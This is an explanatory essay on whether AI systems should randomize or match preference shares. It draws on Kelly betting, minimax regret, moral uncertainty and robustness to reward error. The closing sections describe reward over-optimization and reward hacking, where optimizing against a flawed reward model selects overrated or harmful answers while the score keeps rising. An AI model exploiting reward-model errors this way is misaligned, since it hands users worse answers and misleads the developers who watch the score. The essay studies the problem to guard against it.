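*Sleeping Kelly is a Thirder* (2025) states that someone who expects a series of gambles should maximize the growth rate of their wealth rather than its expected value. The economist Paul Samuelson disputed this kind of claim in a 1971 paper, *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (reprinted as Samuelson, 2011). He accepts that a gambler who follows this rule, known as Kelly's rule, will almost certainly end up richer than someone who follows a different rule, if both gamble for long enough. But this doesn't mean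 that Kelly's rule gives the highest expected utility, because that also depends on how much richer or poorer the gambler is in the unlikely cases.

Samuelson's counterexample is a person whose utility from wealth x is x^γ/γ, where γ is not zero. On even-money bets with two outcomes, this person should divide the stake in the ratio (p/(1 − p))^(1/(1 − γ)) to 1, where p is the probability of the likelier outcome. If p is 70%, someone with γ = 1/2 should divide the stake about 84/16, and someone with γ = −1 about 60/40. At γ = 1, utility is proportional to wealth, and the person should bet everything on the likelier outcome. Only logarithmic utility, the limit as γ approaches zero, gives 70/30. These proportions stay the same however many bets follow.

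Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, accepts Samuelson's points as correct but defends Kelly's rule as a useful way to invest. In one simulation, investors started with $1,000 and made 700 bets with an average profit of 14% on the amount staked. Over 1,000 trials, Kelly's rule produced a median of $17,269, and 870 investors came out ahead, but one ended with $18. Betting half as much produced a median of $8,043, but 954 investors came out ahead and the worst result was $145.

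Ziemba also quotes the economist Harry Markowitz, who argued that one can reasonably call an investment better in the long run than another if, from some point on, it is certain to stay ahead. But *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* finds that the long run can be very long when the risks are high. Kelly accepted that if the game stops after a fixed number of bets, the best policy depends on how the gambler values being broke and being rich.

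Samuelson's objection is weaker in biology. The fastest-growing type of nesting animal becomes the most common whether or not the animals value growth, and Brennan and Lo consider the case for maximizing growth much stronger for populations than for investors. A developer, however, has to decide what to value. Someone who considers total ruin unacceptable has a reason to hedge, but needs a more specific view about partial losses to justify exact matching.

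### Garrabrant's geometric rationality

Garrabrant's (2022) series of blog posts, *Geometric Rationality*, extends the idea from money to conflicting beliefs and values. Geometric methods maximize the expected logarithm of a quantity, or equivalently its geometric mean. They include Kelly betting and Thompson sampling. *Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation* derives Thompson sampling by giving each hypothesis a vote proportional to its probability.

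Garrabrant's case for Kelly betting in *Tyranny of the Epistemic Majority* applies even to a single bet. Suppose someone has $100 and thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads. Garrabrant imagines two possible future selves, one who sees heads and one who sees tails, and gives them $60 and $40 to bet as they like. Each bets on the world it lives in, for a net bet of $20 on heads. Betting all $100 on heads would take the $40 that belongs to the self who sees tails.

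One advantage of this rule is that it doesn't matter how people form groups. Suppose one person with $100 thinks heads has a 60% chance, and so makes a net bet of $20 on heads. A friend with $100 thinks tails has a 90% chance, and so makes a net bet of $80 on tails. Together they make a net bet of $60 on tails, the same as someone with $200 who gives their two estimates equal weight. If everyone instead put all their money on the side they thought likelier, the first two bets would cancel, while the third person would bet $200 on tails.

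Matching preference shares has the same property. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 90% of the first and 40% of the second prefer answer A to answer B. A system that matches gives A 65% of the time, whether it treats them as one population or two. A system that maximizes gives everyone A if it combines the groups, but gives the second group B if it treats them separately.

For conflicting values, Garrabrant uses Nash bargaining, in which the parties choose the option with the highest product of their gains over what each would get without an agreement. Parties with more weight have a higher exponent on their gains. *Respecting your Local Preferences* applies this to a person who is two-thirds committed to saving the world and one-third to playing video games. If t is the share of time spent saving the world, the person maximizes t^(2/3) × (1 − t)^(1/3), which gives t = 2/3. Similarly,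 if 70% of people prefer A, 30% prefer B, and each side's gain is the probability of getting its answer, the bargain gives A 70% of the time. This matches preferences because each side has a claim in proportion to its size, and doesn't depend on anything growing or dying out.

The result changes when the stakes vary. Garrabrant considers five possible situations in which an hour of work does one, two, three, four or five units of good. If the wish to play games counts separately in each situation, the best shares of time for work are 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5. If the wish is only for the most total play across all five, the bargain is to spend all the time playing in the first two and working in the other three. Both bargains differ from a constant two-thirds, and neither requires a random choice, because time, like money, can be divided.

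*Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, an explanation from December 2025, describes one drawback of this approach as giving up the independence axiom, the rule that a preference between two options should not change because both come with the same chance of a third. For example, a couple would choose Boston, which the husband prefers, over Atlanta, which the wife prefers. Then they learn that they might be able to move to San Francisco, which the husband would like even more. They now plan to move to Atlanta if San Francisco falls through, because the husband already has the better prospects. The dispute with expected utility theory is mainly about whether this change is fair or inconsistent. Another drawback is that the bargain depends on what each party would get without an agreement, which may not be obvious when there are many parties.

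### One model with many users

A widely used AI model can create the kind of shared risk that makes hedging worthwhile. If the model always recommends the same option, everyone who takes the advice is exposed to that option's failure. Researchers call the widespread use of one model "algorithmic monoculture". *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan in which each organization seems to do best by using the same scoring rule, but society may do worse than it would with independent, less accurate evaluators.

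Sampling several answers from one model doesn't make its errors independent. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.68 between the errors that separate runs of the same model made on the same questions, so ten copies had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy, a difference within the margin of error.

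According to *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026), the estimated excess agreement between models can nearly disappear under a different assumption about how independent models would behave. This matters more for comparing models from different companies than for hedging, which depends on whether one event would harm all the users at once.

Shared errors justify hedging only if the losses also compound or are irreversible. A bad drink recommendation may disappoint a million people, but those losses add rather than compound, so the model has no reason to hedge. The same is true of the losses of Kelly's gambler, who can bet only one dollar a week.

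Advice about software security could be different. Suppose an assistant advises most of the world's programmers on which of two encryption libraries to use. Each year there is a 1% chance that attackers find a flaw in library A and a 2% chance that they find one in library B, but never both. A flaw destroys every system that relies on that library, and the industry can rebuild only in proportion to what survives. The highest long-run growth comes from recommending A to a share f of programmers that maximizes

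0.02 ln f + 0.01 ln(1 − f)

The best f is 2/3. As with the two roads, it doesn't depend on preference shares. If all the programmers prefer A because it is safer, matching their preferences would leave the industry without a hedge. Preference shares would be a guide only if they happened to equal the relevant probabilities, and even then exact matching would be best only under Brennan and Lo's condition.

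There is no case for hedging if a flaw destroys half or less of what relies on the library, because recommending A to everyone then gives the highest growth. Recommending A to everyone is also better if losses simply add up, since it puts 1% of systems at risk in an average year, compared with 1.33% under the hedge. A developer who can detect a flaw and move users to the other library before the damage spreads also has less need to hedge.

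Hedging is worse for the programmers who get B, and they could object to it, because their own risk is 2% instead of 1%. They bear the extra risk for the sake of the industry as a whole, much as some nesting animals choose the plateau although the valley is more likely to be dry.

As with the crowded bar, the developer can split users without randomizing. It can assign two thirds of accounts to A and one third to B, and make sure that programmers working on the same critical system don't all depend on one library. Deliberate assignment is safer than chance in small groups. If ten animals each choose the valley with a probability of 0.75, there is a 5.6% chance that all ten will nest there, where a rainy day would kill them all. Deliberate assignment also prevents programmers from undoing the hedge by asking again until the assistant recommends A.

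## Uncertainty about what people value

A developer who understands the risks of each option may still not know which one people value more. This uncertainty does not by itself favor a mixture of answers. Suppose there is a 60% chance that 70 of every 100 people prefer answer A, and a 40% chance that 70 of every 100 prefer answer B. Always giving A satisfies 54 people in 100 on average, and always giving B satisfies 46. Giving A 60% of the time and B otherwise satisfies about 51.

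Bayesian decision theory generalizes this calculation. A decision-maker assigns a probability to every possibility, then chooses the option with the highest expected value. Here that means always giving A. This conclusion holds if the developer accepts the probabilities, the system makes one choice for each person, and only the average result matters.

### Choosing without probabilities

Sometimes nobody can assign the probabilities with any confidence. Suppose a developer asks users which answer they prefer, 60% of them reply, and 70% of those who reply prefer A. The developer knows nothing about the other 40%, so A's share among all users could be anywhere from 42% (if none of them prefer A) to 82% (if all of them do). Asking more people would not narrow this range if 40% of them again failed to reply.

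Economists call this partial identification, because the data narrow a quantity to a range but not to a single value. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, describes ways to decide in such cases without treating one possibility as true. One is the minimax-regret rule, which means choosing the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest.

If A's share is really 82%, A satisfies 82 people in 100 and B satisfies 18, so giving everyone B would have a regret of 64. If A's share is really 42%, A satisfies 42 and B satisfies 58, so giving everyone A would have a regret of 16. A system that gives B to a fraction δ of people has a regret of 64δ in the first case and 16(1 − δ) in the second. The larger of the two regrets is smallest when they are equal, at δ = 0.2. The rule therefore gives A to 80% of people and B to 20%, and its regret is at most 12.8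 people in 100.

More generally, suppose A's average value lies between L_A and U_A, B's lies between L_B and U_B, and either could be better. The fraction of the population that gets B is then

(U_B − L_A) / [(U_B − L_A) + (U_A − L_B)]

The numerator is the largest amount by which B could beat A, and the other term in the denominator is the largest amount by which A could beat B. Manski explains that giving everyone the same answer risks one large mistake, while dividing the population guarantees a mistake for some people but limits the total size of the mistake.

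Another rule for choosing without probabilities is maximin, which picks the policy with the best worst-case result. Suppose A's value is between 40 and 60 on some scale and B's is between 20 and 90. Maximin gives everyone A, because A is worth at least 40 and B may be worth only 20. Minimax regret gives B to 5/9 of people, because B could be better by up to 50 and A by only up to 40. If the developer had to give everyone the same answer, minimax regret would choose B.

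Maximin doesn't divide the population in this example because A and B can both be at their worst at the same time, and moving anyone from A to B would make the outcome in that case worse. Preference shares are different because a low share for A means a high share for B. If A's share could be above or below 50%, maximin gives a 50/50 split, as in Zollman's case of a share between 40% and 80%.

The minimax-regret split depends on what share of users reply. If 70% of those who reply prefer A, the rule gives A to 57% of people when 25% of users reply, to 70% when 50% reply, to 80% when 60% reply, and to everyone when 72% or more reply. At a 50% response rate, the rule always matches the split among those who replied. This match is a coincidence of the response rate, and a developer who knew everyone's preferences would have no reason to split people between A and the alternative.

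A Bayesian can object that the rule depends only on the extreme cases. When 60% of users reply, giving A to 80% of people is at least as good on average as giving it to everyone only if the developer expects no more than 20% of the silent users to prefer A. Since 70% of those who replied prefer it, that would be strange to expect. A developer who thinks the silent users are even roughly like those who replied should give everyone A.

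In *Econometrics for Decision Making*, Manski (2019) says that there is no clearly best way to choose among options when none is at least as good as another in every possible case, and he does not claim that minimax regret is the only reasonable rule. Minimax regret may also leave the size of the split undetermined, because *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) shows that several policies based on the same data can often tie for the smallest worst-case regret.

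A small sample can remove the need to split the population. According to *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), minimax regret follows the sample's result when the range that more data could not narrow is small compared with the sampling error. It splits the population once that range is large enough, and does not use the data if the range is very large. One way to understand the first case is that the rule evaluates a policy before the sample is drawn, so random sampling makes the choice unpredictable, as a coin toss would.

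### Disliking large regrets

A developer may also want to avoid giving everyone the wrong answer because of a few chance results. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu, 2024) gives the example of a hypothetical trial in which a new treatment has 100 successes and 99 failures. A success counts as +1, a failure as −1 and the existing treatment as 0. The usual rule gives everyone the new treatment if its average result is positive, so everyone gets it here, but nobody would if one success had been a failure.

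An alternative proposal is to minimize the worst-case average of squared regret. This rule gives the new treatment to 54% of the population, or to 46% if one success becomes a failure.

A simple case shows why squaring leads to posterior matching. Suppose A is better with probability p, and the better answer is better by one unit, whichever it is. If a system gives A to a fraction q of people, its regret is 1 − q if A is better and q if B is better. The expected squared regret is

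p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

Its derivative is zero when p(1 − q) = (1 − p)q, so q = p. Without the squares, the expression is linear in q, so the best choice is to give everyone the answer that is more likely to be better.

Kitagawa and colleagues prove that the worst case for their rule has this symmetrical form. The true effect is equally likely to be about 1.23 standard errors above zero or the same distance below it. If t is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, the fraction of people who get the new treatment is

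exp(2.46t) / (1 + exp(2.46t))

This equals the probability that the treatment is better, given the data and those two possibilities. So the system does posterior matching even if it will never see more data.

With other starting beliefs, the rule differs from posterior matching, because squaring gives more weight to possibilities in which more is at stake. Kitagawa and colleagues calculated the results in the table, assuming for the second and fourth columns that every effect size was equally likely at the start.

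| Estimated effect, in standard errors | Probability that the treatment is better | Fraction treated, smallest worst-case squared regret | Fraction treated, smallest average squared regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 65% | 69% |
| 0.84 | 80% | 89% | 94% |
| 2.33 | 99% | 99.7% | 99.97% |

Like other forms of posterior matching, the rule gives almost no weight to a well-measured minority.

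Avoiding large regrets can raise the average regret. In another example, the new treatment raises the average outcome by 1, but the only evidence is one observation with a standard deviation of 1. There is a 16% chance that this observation is negative, in which case nobody gets the treatment under the usual rule and the whole benefit is lost. The mean-square rule reduces the chance of losing more than 95% of the benefit to 1.4%. It also lowers the mean squared regret from 0.159 to 0.113, but it raises the average regret from 0.159 to 0.209.

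Kitagawa and colleagues defend this trade by showing that mean squared regret equals the square of the average regret plus the variance in how well people end up. Someone who minimizes it accepts a worse average for a more predictable result. They also link mean squared regret to axioms for "regret aversion" that Takashi Hayashi proposed in 2008.

Those axioms allow any exponent greater than 1, but the shares match the posterior probabilities exactly only when the exponent is 2. If A is better with probability 80% and the stakes are symmetrical, 94% of people get A with an exponent of 1.5 and 67% with an exponent of 3. Similarly, Kelly's gambler bets in proportion to the probabilities only with logarithmic utility.

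The result also depends on squaring the regret of the whole population. If the formula squared each person's regret separately, the best choice would again be to give everyone the likelier answer. A developer who uses the rule must therefore think that a bad answer is worse when many other people get one too. That may be true of a vaccine program, where a large-scale failure could overwhelm hospitals, but it is hard to see why it would be true of dinner suggestions.

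A language model also answers thousands of different questions. If its mistakes are independent, they largely average out, so the developer gains little from making each one more predictable, and doing so still raises average regret. The case for squaring is stronger for a single large decision.

Squaring regret favors dividing the population more strongly than ordinary minimax regret does when even unlimited data could give only ranges, not single values. Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2023), in *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification*, find that the best rule in this case always divides the population, and that the split moves closer to 50/50 as the range widens.

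Kitagawa and colleagues suggest reporting their fraction as a measure of how strong the evidence is, without using it to divide people between options. An AI system could likewise tell each user that the case for A is only slightly better than the case for B, instead of giving B to 46% of them.

### Learning by trial

So far the system has learned nothing from its own answers. Now suppose it sees only whether each user likes the answer they get, so it has to try B to learn how popular B is.

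Thompson sampling deals with this problem by randomizing. The system might start by treating every approval rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely for each answer. When a user asks the question, the system draws one possible rate for A and one for B at random from its current beliefs, then gives the answer with the higher draw. It updates its beliefs about that answer based on whether the user likes it, and repeats the process with the next user. The probability that it gives A therefore equals the probability, under its current beliefs, that A has the higher approval rate.

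The first user has a 50% chance of getting A. If they get A and like it, the second user's chance of getting A is 67%. Once 7 of 10 users have liked A and 3 of 10 have liked B, the chance of giving A is about 96%. With 70 of 100 and 30 of 100, it is practically 100%.

Preference matching would still give A 70% of the time, no matter how many users the system had observed, because more data don't make the users agree.

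The randomness fades slowly if the answers are about equally popular. If 510 of 1,000 users have liked A and 490 of 1,000 have liked B, the system still gives B about 19% of the time. This does little harm because B satisfies almost as many people. Some randomness also remains useful if tastes change, since old evidence becomes less reliable. The right amount depends on how quickly tastes change rather than on the current shares.

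The argument is weaker when the developer can learn what people prefer in other ways. An annotator who compares A and B side by side reveals which one they prefer, regardless of which the system gives its users. A system can also explore without randomness, for example by choosing the answer whose approval rate could plausibly be the highest. Users who get B while the system is learning are worse off, mostly for the benefit of later users, so a developer needs a reason to experiment on them instead of paying annotators.

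### Repeated tries at an unknown goal

An agent that keeps trying until it succeeds has a different reason to randomize. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a cookie hidden in one of two jars. An agent that always looks in the same jar may never find it.

Suppose answer i is the right one with probability p_i, and the agent gives it with probability π_i on every try, without remembering what it has tried before. If i is right, the agent needs 1/π_i tries on average. Averaging over the possible right answers gives the expected number of tries:

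Σ p_i / π_i

At the minimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another does not change this sum, so p_i/π_i² is the same for every answer and each π_i is proportional to the square root of p_i.

If A is right with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, the square roots of these probabilities are in a 2 to 1 ratio, so the agent should give A two thirds of the time.

| Policy | Expected tries if A is right | Expected tries if B is right | Average |
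|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | Infinite | Infinite |
| Matching: A 80% of the time | 1.25 | 5 | 2 |
| Square-root rule: A 67% of the time | 1.5 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Uniform choice: A 50% of the time | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A first, then B | 1 | 2 | 1.2 |

Matching the probabilities does no better on average than ignoring them. Under matching, each term p_i/π_i equals 1, so the expected number of tries is n, the number of possible answers. Choosing uniformly also takes n tries on average.

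The same result appears in work on file sharing. Cohen and Shenker (2002), in *Replication Strategies in Unstructured Peer-to-Peer Networks*, studied how many copies of each file a network should hold when computers look for files by asking other computers at random. Copying every file equally often and copying files in proportion to demand lead to equally long searches on average. Any strategy between the two does better, and copying in proportion to the square root of demand is best.

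Security checks can have the same structure. According to Scientific American's *Math against Profiling*, the researcher William Press found that selecting people for screening by ethnicity is no more effective than selecting them at random. He found that the best method is square-root sampling, in which someone nine times as likely to be a threat faces three times as many checks.

Eysenbach and Levine connect the rule with the entropy bonus. An agent that maximizes expected reward plus entropy will follow the square-root rule if its reward for each answer is half the logarithm of the probability that the answer is right. For a model trained on Bradley–Terry rewards, this corresponds to an entropy weight of 2 instead of the 1 that preference matching requires, so 70/30 becomes about 60/40. A 70/30 policy would be the right one for repeated tries only if the user wanted A with a probability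 of about 84%. (They also prove a result about rewards that an adversary chooses, which is a separate reason for randomizing.)

The calculation assumes that the user never gives up, which is why always giving A has an infinite average. If the user will try only once, always giving A is best. If the user will try exactly twice and the agent gives A with probability q, both tries fail with probability

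0.8(1 − q)² + 0.2q²

This is the same formula as the expected squared regret, so it is lowest when q = 0.8. Matching is therefore the best policy for two tries without memory. It succeeds 84% of the time, compared with 80% for always giving A.

However, an agent that remembers its first answer succeeds every time, because it can try A and then B. Eysenbach and Levine mention a physician who prescribes one medicine after another until the patient recovers, but a physician with medical records would take earlier failures into account when choosing the next medicine. When a user rejects a model's answer and asks for another, the application can usually show the model the rejected answer. The square-root rule is useful mainly when that information is missing, for instance because the user has started a new conversation.

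### Chances for moral theories

A person may also be uncertain about morality, thinking that one moral theory is probably right without being sure of it. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gives the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Kira has 40% credence, or degree of belief, in a theory that counts only human welfare and so recommends the pork pie, the meal Kira would enjoy most. Kira has 30% credence in a theory that also counts the welfare of vertebrates and recommends the linguine, 10% in one that counts all animals and recommends the curry, and 20% in one that forbids eating pork and permits either of the other meals.

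If Kira follows the theory in which she has the highest credence, she eats the pork pie, although she is 60% sure that this is wrong. This approach also depends on how one counts theories. Someone with 10% credence in egoism and 90% in utilitarianism would have to follow egoism if the 90% were split equally among ten versions of utilitarianism. Choosing the meal most likely to be permissible avoids that problem and favors the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible. But this rule ignores how much is at stake according to each theory.

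*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) presents the main rival, which is to maximize expected choiceworthiness. Each option gets a score under each theory, and Kira chooses the option with the highest average score, weighted by her credence in each theory. She would probably eat the curry, because the animals' interests matter so much more than a slightly better dinner. This is the Bayesian baseline with moral theories in place of facts, and it gives no reason to randomize. One difficulty is that nobody knows how to put different theories on one scale. Another is that a very improbable theory can dominate the decision if its stakes are high enough, as might a theory on which killing an insect is as bad as killing a person.

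Newberry and Ord propose an imaginary parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. The delegates bargain and then vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. If each delegate voted for a favorite meal without bargaining, Kira would have a 40% chance of eating pork. But every side has a reason to look for a compromise, because another side might win. The delegates would probably settle on the curry, since none of them strongly objects to it.

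In Newberry and Ord's proposal, the delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes wins. Newberry and Ord chose this rule to avoid the risk of drawing an option that almost every delegate opposes. The proposal therefore gives theories proportional bargaining power but still leads to a definite choice.

In a parliament of three equally probable theories, option A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A, each by two thirds of the votes. A person who consults the parliament about one choice at a time may then make a series of choices that is worse, according to every theory, than some other series. A single vote on all of life's choices would solve this, but nobody could work out the result.

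An alternative is to divide resources rather than chances. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) describes a donor torn between paying for deworming pills abroad and supporting local soup kitchens. Many people think the donor should split the money in proportion to the donor's credence in each moral theory, and some large philanthropic organizations do something similar.

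Splitting resources between two causes works less well if they interfere with each other. Someone who gives equal amounts to a fertility program and a contraception program may achieve nothing because the effects cancel out. An AI system that sent half of its users to each program would have the same problem.

Proportional division also doesn't determine what to do when an action is all or nothing. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider someone who could push a man in front of a trolley to save two others. This person has 10% credence in a theory that requires pushing and 90% in one that forbids it. Kaczmarek and colleagues think the person should not push, but a lottery based on credence would have them push one time in ten.

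Another of their examples shows that a lottery can be worse than a compromise according to every theory involved. Ten giraffes are trapped in mine shaft A and 20 canaries in shaft B, and both shafts are about to flood. Blocking one shaft saves all the animals in it and drowns those in the other. Blocking neither saves six giraffes and 12 canaries. Splitting the bricks evenly between the shafts kills all the animals. The person deciding has equal credence in Peter Singer's view, on which a canary's life counts as much as a giraffe's, and Shelly Kagan's, on which it counts a quarter as much.

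| Choice | Value on Singer's view | Value on Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 10 | 10 |
| Block shaft B | 20 | 5 |
| Toss a coin between A and B | 15 | 7.5 |
| Block neither | 18 | 9 |
| Split the bricks | 0 | 0 |

Tossing a coin gives each theory an equal chance, but it is worse than blocking neither shaft under both theories. So if a coin toss decides the matter when the delegates fail to agree, they should agree to block neither. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness also means blocking neither, which averages 13.5 across the two theories, compared with 12.5 for blocking shaft B. But that calculation assumes that a giraffe's life is worth the same on both scales, and bargaining avoids that kind of comparison.

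A developer who gave moral theories chances proportional to the system's credence in them would still not be matching people's preferences, because credence in a theory is not the share of people who hold it. If 70% of people think that eating meat is permissible and 30% think it is wrong, a system that has considered the arguments might have 60% credence that it is wrong. Proportional chances would then favor the minority's view. Using the 70/30 split as the system's credence would treat each person's opinion as equally good evidence about morality. But even if opinions were equally good evidence, a large majority would usually be strong evidence for its view, and the system's credence in that view could be well above 70%.

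## Protection against a wrong reward function

A developer may be mistaken in believing that the system knows what people value, because the reward model gives some answers the wrong score. Maximizing makes such mistakes more harmful, since an answer can get the top score either by being good or by being overrated. Adding entropy to the objective limits the harm from some of these errors. With an entropy weight of one, the result is preference matching, so the need to limit this harm could justify matching even if no minority has a claim to a share of the answers.

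### Why the top score is usually too high

Suppose ten answers are equally good, and the reward model scores each one either a point too high or a point too low, with equal probability. The errors average zero, but the top score is a point too high unless all ten scores are too low, which happens about 1 time in 1,000.

The same thing happens when some answers really are better than others. Suppose the true values and the errors both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The top-scoring answer has an average score of 3.5 when chosen from 100 answers and 5.4 when chosen from 10,000. On average, half of the score is error in both cases. Searching through more answers still helps, because the average true value rises from 1.8 to 2.7, but the score rises about twice as much.

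*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) describes this as the most basic case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In one of the paper's experiments, the true reward fell with nearly all the reward models tested, which suggests that the models' errors were more complex than random noise.

Searching harder does harm when the reward model makes its largest errors on bad answers. Suppose the model scores most answers at their true worth, and these scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. One answer in 100,000 is worth −100, but the model scores it 2. A system using best-of-N samples N answers and gives the user the one with the highest score.

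| Answers sampled | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 1.01 | −0.01 |
| 10,000 | 1.10 | −8.61 |

The average score rises all the way down the table, so a developer who watched only the score would see nothing wrong.

### Over-optimization in language models

Researchers call this pattern over-optimization. To measure it, they need to know the true reward, so they usually use a large reward model in place of people and train smaller ones on its judgments. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a large model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. They applied best-of-N to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers to each, and recorded the highest true reward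 each small model could achieve.

This peak grew roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which is only 40% larger for 300,000 comparisons than for 600. The pattern persisted when the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the comparisons. Aouad and colleagues also prove, in a simplified model, that the possible gain depends on whichever is smaller, the logarithm of the amount of relevant data or the KL divergence from the starting model. Once the divergence exceeds what the data can support, further optimization brings no gain and may do harm. They have not tested this with human judges.

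Reward errors matter most among the highest-scoring answers. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compared reward models that reversed the ranking of the best answers with models that reversed the ranking of the worst. When the errors were at the top, performance could look acceptable at a small KL divergence but collapsed as the divergence grew. A reward model that ranks the best answers correctly is good enough for training, even if it is wrong about the bad ones.

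Changing the training method doesn't remove the problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports similar declines under RLHF, under DPO and when a system selects among finished answers. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before. Good results in training offer little reassurance either. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which the reward model seems to predict acceptability well, yet RLHF lowers the share of acceptable answers.

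### How entropy works as insurance

To see how entropy can help, imagine that a developer chooses a policy and then an opponent changes the reward function to make that policy do as badly as possible. The opponent knows the policy's probabilities but can make only certain changes. In their 2019 paper, Eysenbach and Levine let the opponent choose any probability distribution q over the answers and replace each reward r_i with

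r′_i = r_i − ln q_i

The policy's expected reward is then

Σ π_i r_i − Σ π_i ln q_i

The opponent controls only the second sum. Including its minus sign, that term equals the policy's entropy plus the KL divergence of π from q. The divergence is never negative and is zero when q = π, so the opponent does the most damage by copying the policy's own probabilities. The worst case is therefore

Σ π_i r_i + entropy of π

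This is the objective that produces preference matching, so the matching policy has the best worst case against this opponent.

The set of possible rewards can also be written without q. Since q_i = exp(r_i − r′_i) and the q_i add up to one, the opponent must satisfy

ln Σ exp(r_i − r′_i) ≤ 0

The left side is the log-sum-exp of the changes. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) proves a version for tasks with many steps, with a constant ε in place of zero. Xiao and colleagues derive the same constraint for preference matching. For a single answer, a higher ε lets the opponent lower every reward by the same amount, which doesn't change the best policy.

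However, ε affects what the guarantee means. When it is zero, no q_i can exceed one, so the opponent can only raise rewards. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues point out in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) that this is odd protection, since the usual worry is that an answer is worse than its score. They solve the problem by replacing the entropy bonus with a KL penalty relative to a uniform distribution. The best policy stays the same, but ε becomes ln k, where k is the number of answers. The constraint then requires the average of exp(r_i − r′_i) over all the answers to be at most one.

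### Which errors the insurance covers

Suppose that 70% of people prefer A and 30% prefer B, so the rewards are 0.85 and 0. Let d_A and d_B be the amounts by which the reward model overrates each answer, with negative numbers for underrating. The set contains all the errors for which

½ exp(d_A) + ½ exp(d_B) ≤ 1

In this set, the reward model can overrate A only if it underrates B by more. For example, it can overrate A by 0.3 if it underrates B by at least 0.43. The set excludes cases where it overrates both answers, or overrates one and is right about the other. It also excludes overrating either answer by ln 2 (about 0.69) or more. Underrating both answers is always in the set, but it is harmless because the policy then does better than expected.

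| Policy | Expected reward if the scores are right | Worst case in the set |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Matching, 70/30 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Coin toss | 0.42 | 0.42 |

In the worst case for the matching policy, A and B are both really worth 0.51, so it makes no difference which one the system gives. Compared with always giving A, matching loses about 0.25 if the scores are right, but its worst case is 0.36 better.

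Eysenbach and Levine tested the idea on four simulated control tasks. Agents trained with and without an entropy bonus both did well on the original reward, but only those trained with it did well on the worst reward in the set. In another simulation, a robot had to put a peg in a hole. When the researchers moved the hole by 1.5 to 2 centimeters, only the robot trained with an entropy bonus still succeeded, because it had learned many routes to the goal. Neither robot could cope with larger changes. Eysenbach and Levine stress that the protection requires a fairly large weight on entropy, and don't claim their method is the best.

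### Whether matching buys the right amount

With a weight of α on entropy, the constraint becomes that the average of exp(d_i/α) over the k answers is at most one, where d_i is the amount by which the reward model overrates answer i. Under this constraint, the model can overrate an answer by just under α × ln k at most. A larger α therefore protects against larger errors, but it gives up more reward when the scores are right.

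Preference matching fixes α at 1, but its derivation doesn't show that this is the right amount of protection. The value comes from the Bradley–Terry formula and doesn't depend on how accurate the reward model is. If 70 of 100 randomly chosen people prefer A, the estimated reward gap has a standard error of about 0.22. If 7,000 of 10,000 do, the standard error is about 0.02. A developer with the larger sample needs much less protection against sampling error, but matching gives B 30% of the time in both cases. But a reward model that has never seen a certain kind of answer may be wrong by several units, far more than matching protects against when there are only two answers.

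The constraint allows larger errors when there are more possible answers. There are about 10^47 possible sequences of ten tokens, so the reward model can overrate one of them by as much as 108. In the worst case for a sensible answer, the reward model greatly overrates it and underrates a vast number of meaningless ones. Plain preference matching protects against that possibility, although nobody needs it to, which is another way to understand why it produced gibberish.

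The guarantee also concerns the worst case, so it faces the same objection as minimax regret. A developer who can estimate how likely each error is would do better to correct each score for its expected error and then choose the answer with the highest corrected score.

### Matching a distribution of good outcomes

Distribution matching, a broader proposal for safer AI, starts from the same mathematics. The developer converts the reward function into a target distribution, in which better outcomes are more probable, and trains the system so that the distribution of actual outcomes matches the target as closely as possible. If many outcomes are acceptable, the system should sometimes produce each of them. A maximizing system would instead pursue the single outcome with the highest reward, where the reward function is most likely to be wrong.

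Matching protects well against a wrong reward function if good answers greatly outnumber the overrated ones. Suppose the reward model scores one disastrous answer a point above the best good answer. Maximizing always gives the disastrous answer. If there is only one good answer, matching is only a little better, giving the disastrous answer 73% of the time. If there are 1,000 equally good answers, matching gives the disastrous one only 0.3% of the time.

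Supporters of distribution matching also argue that many catastrophes, such as a universe full of paperclips, have low entropy, so a system that values entropy would avoid them. But high entropy does not guarantee a good outcome, since random text has very high entropy and is useless.

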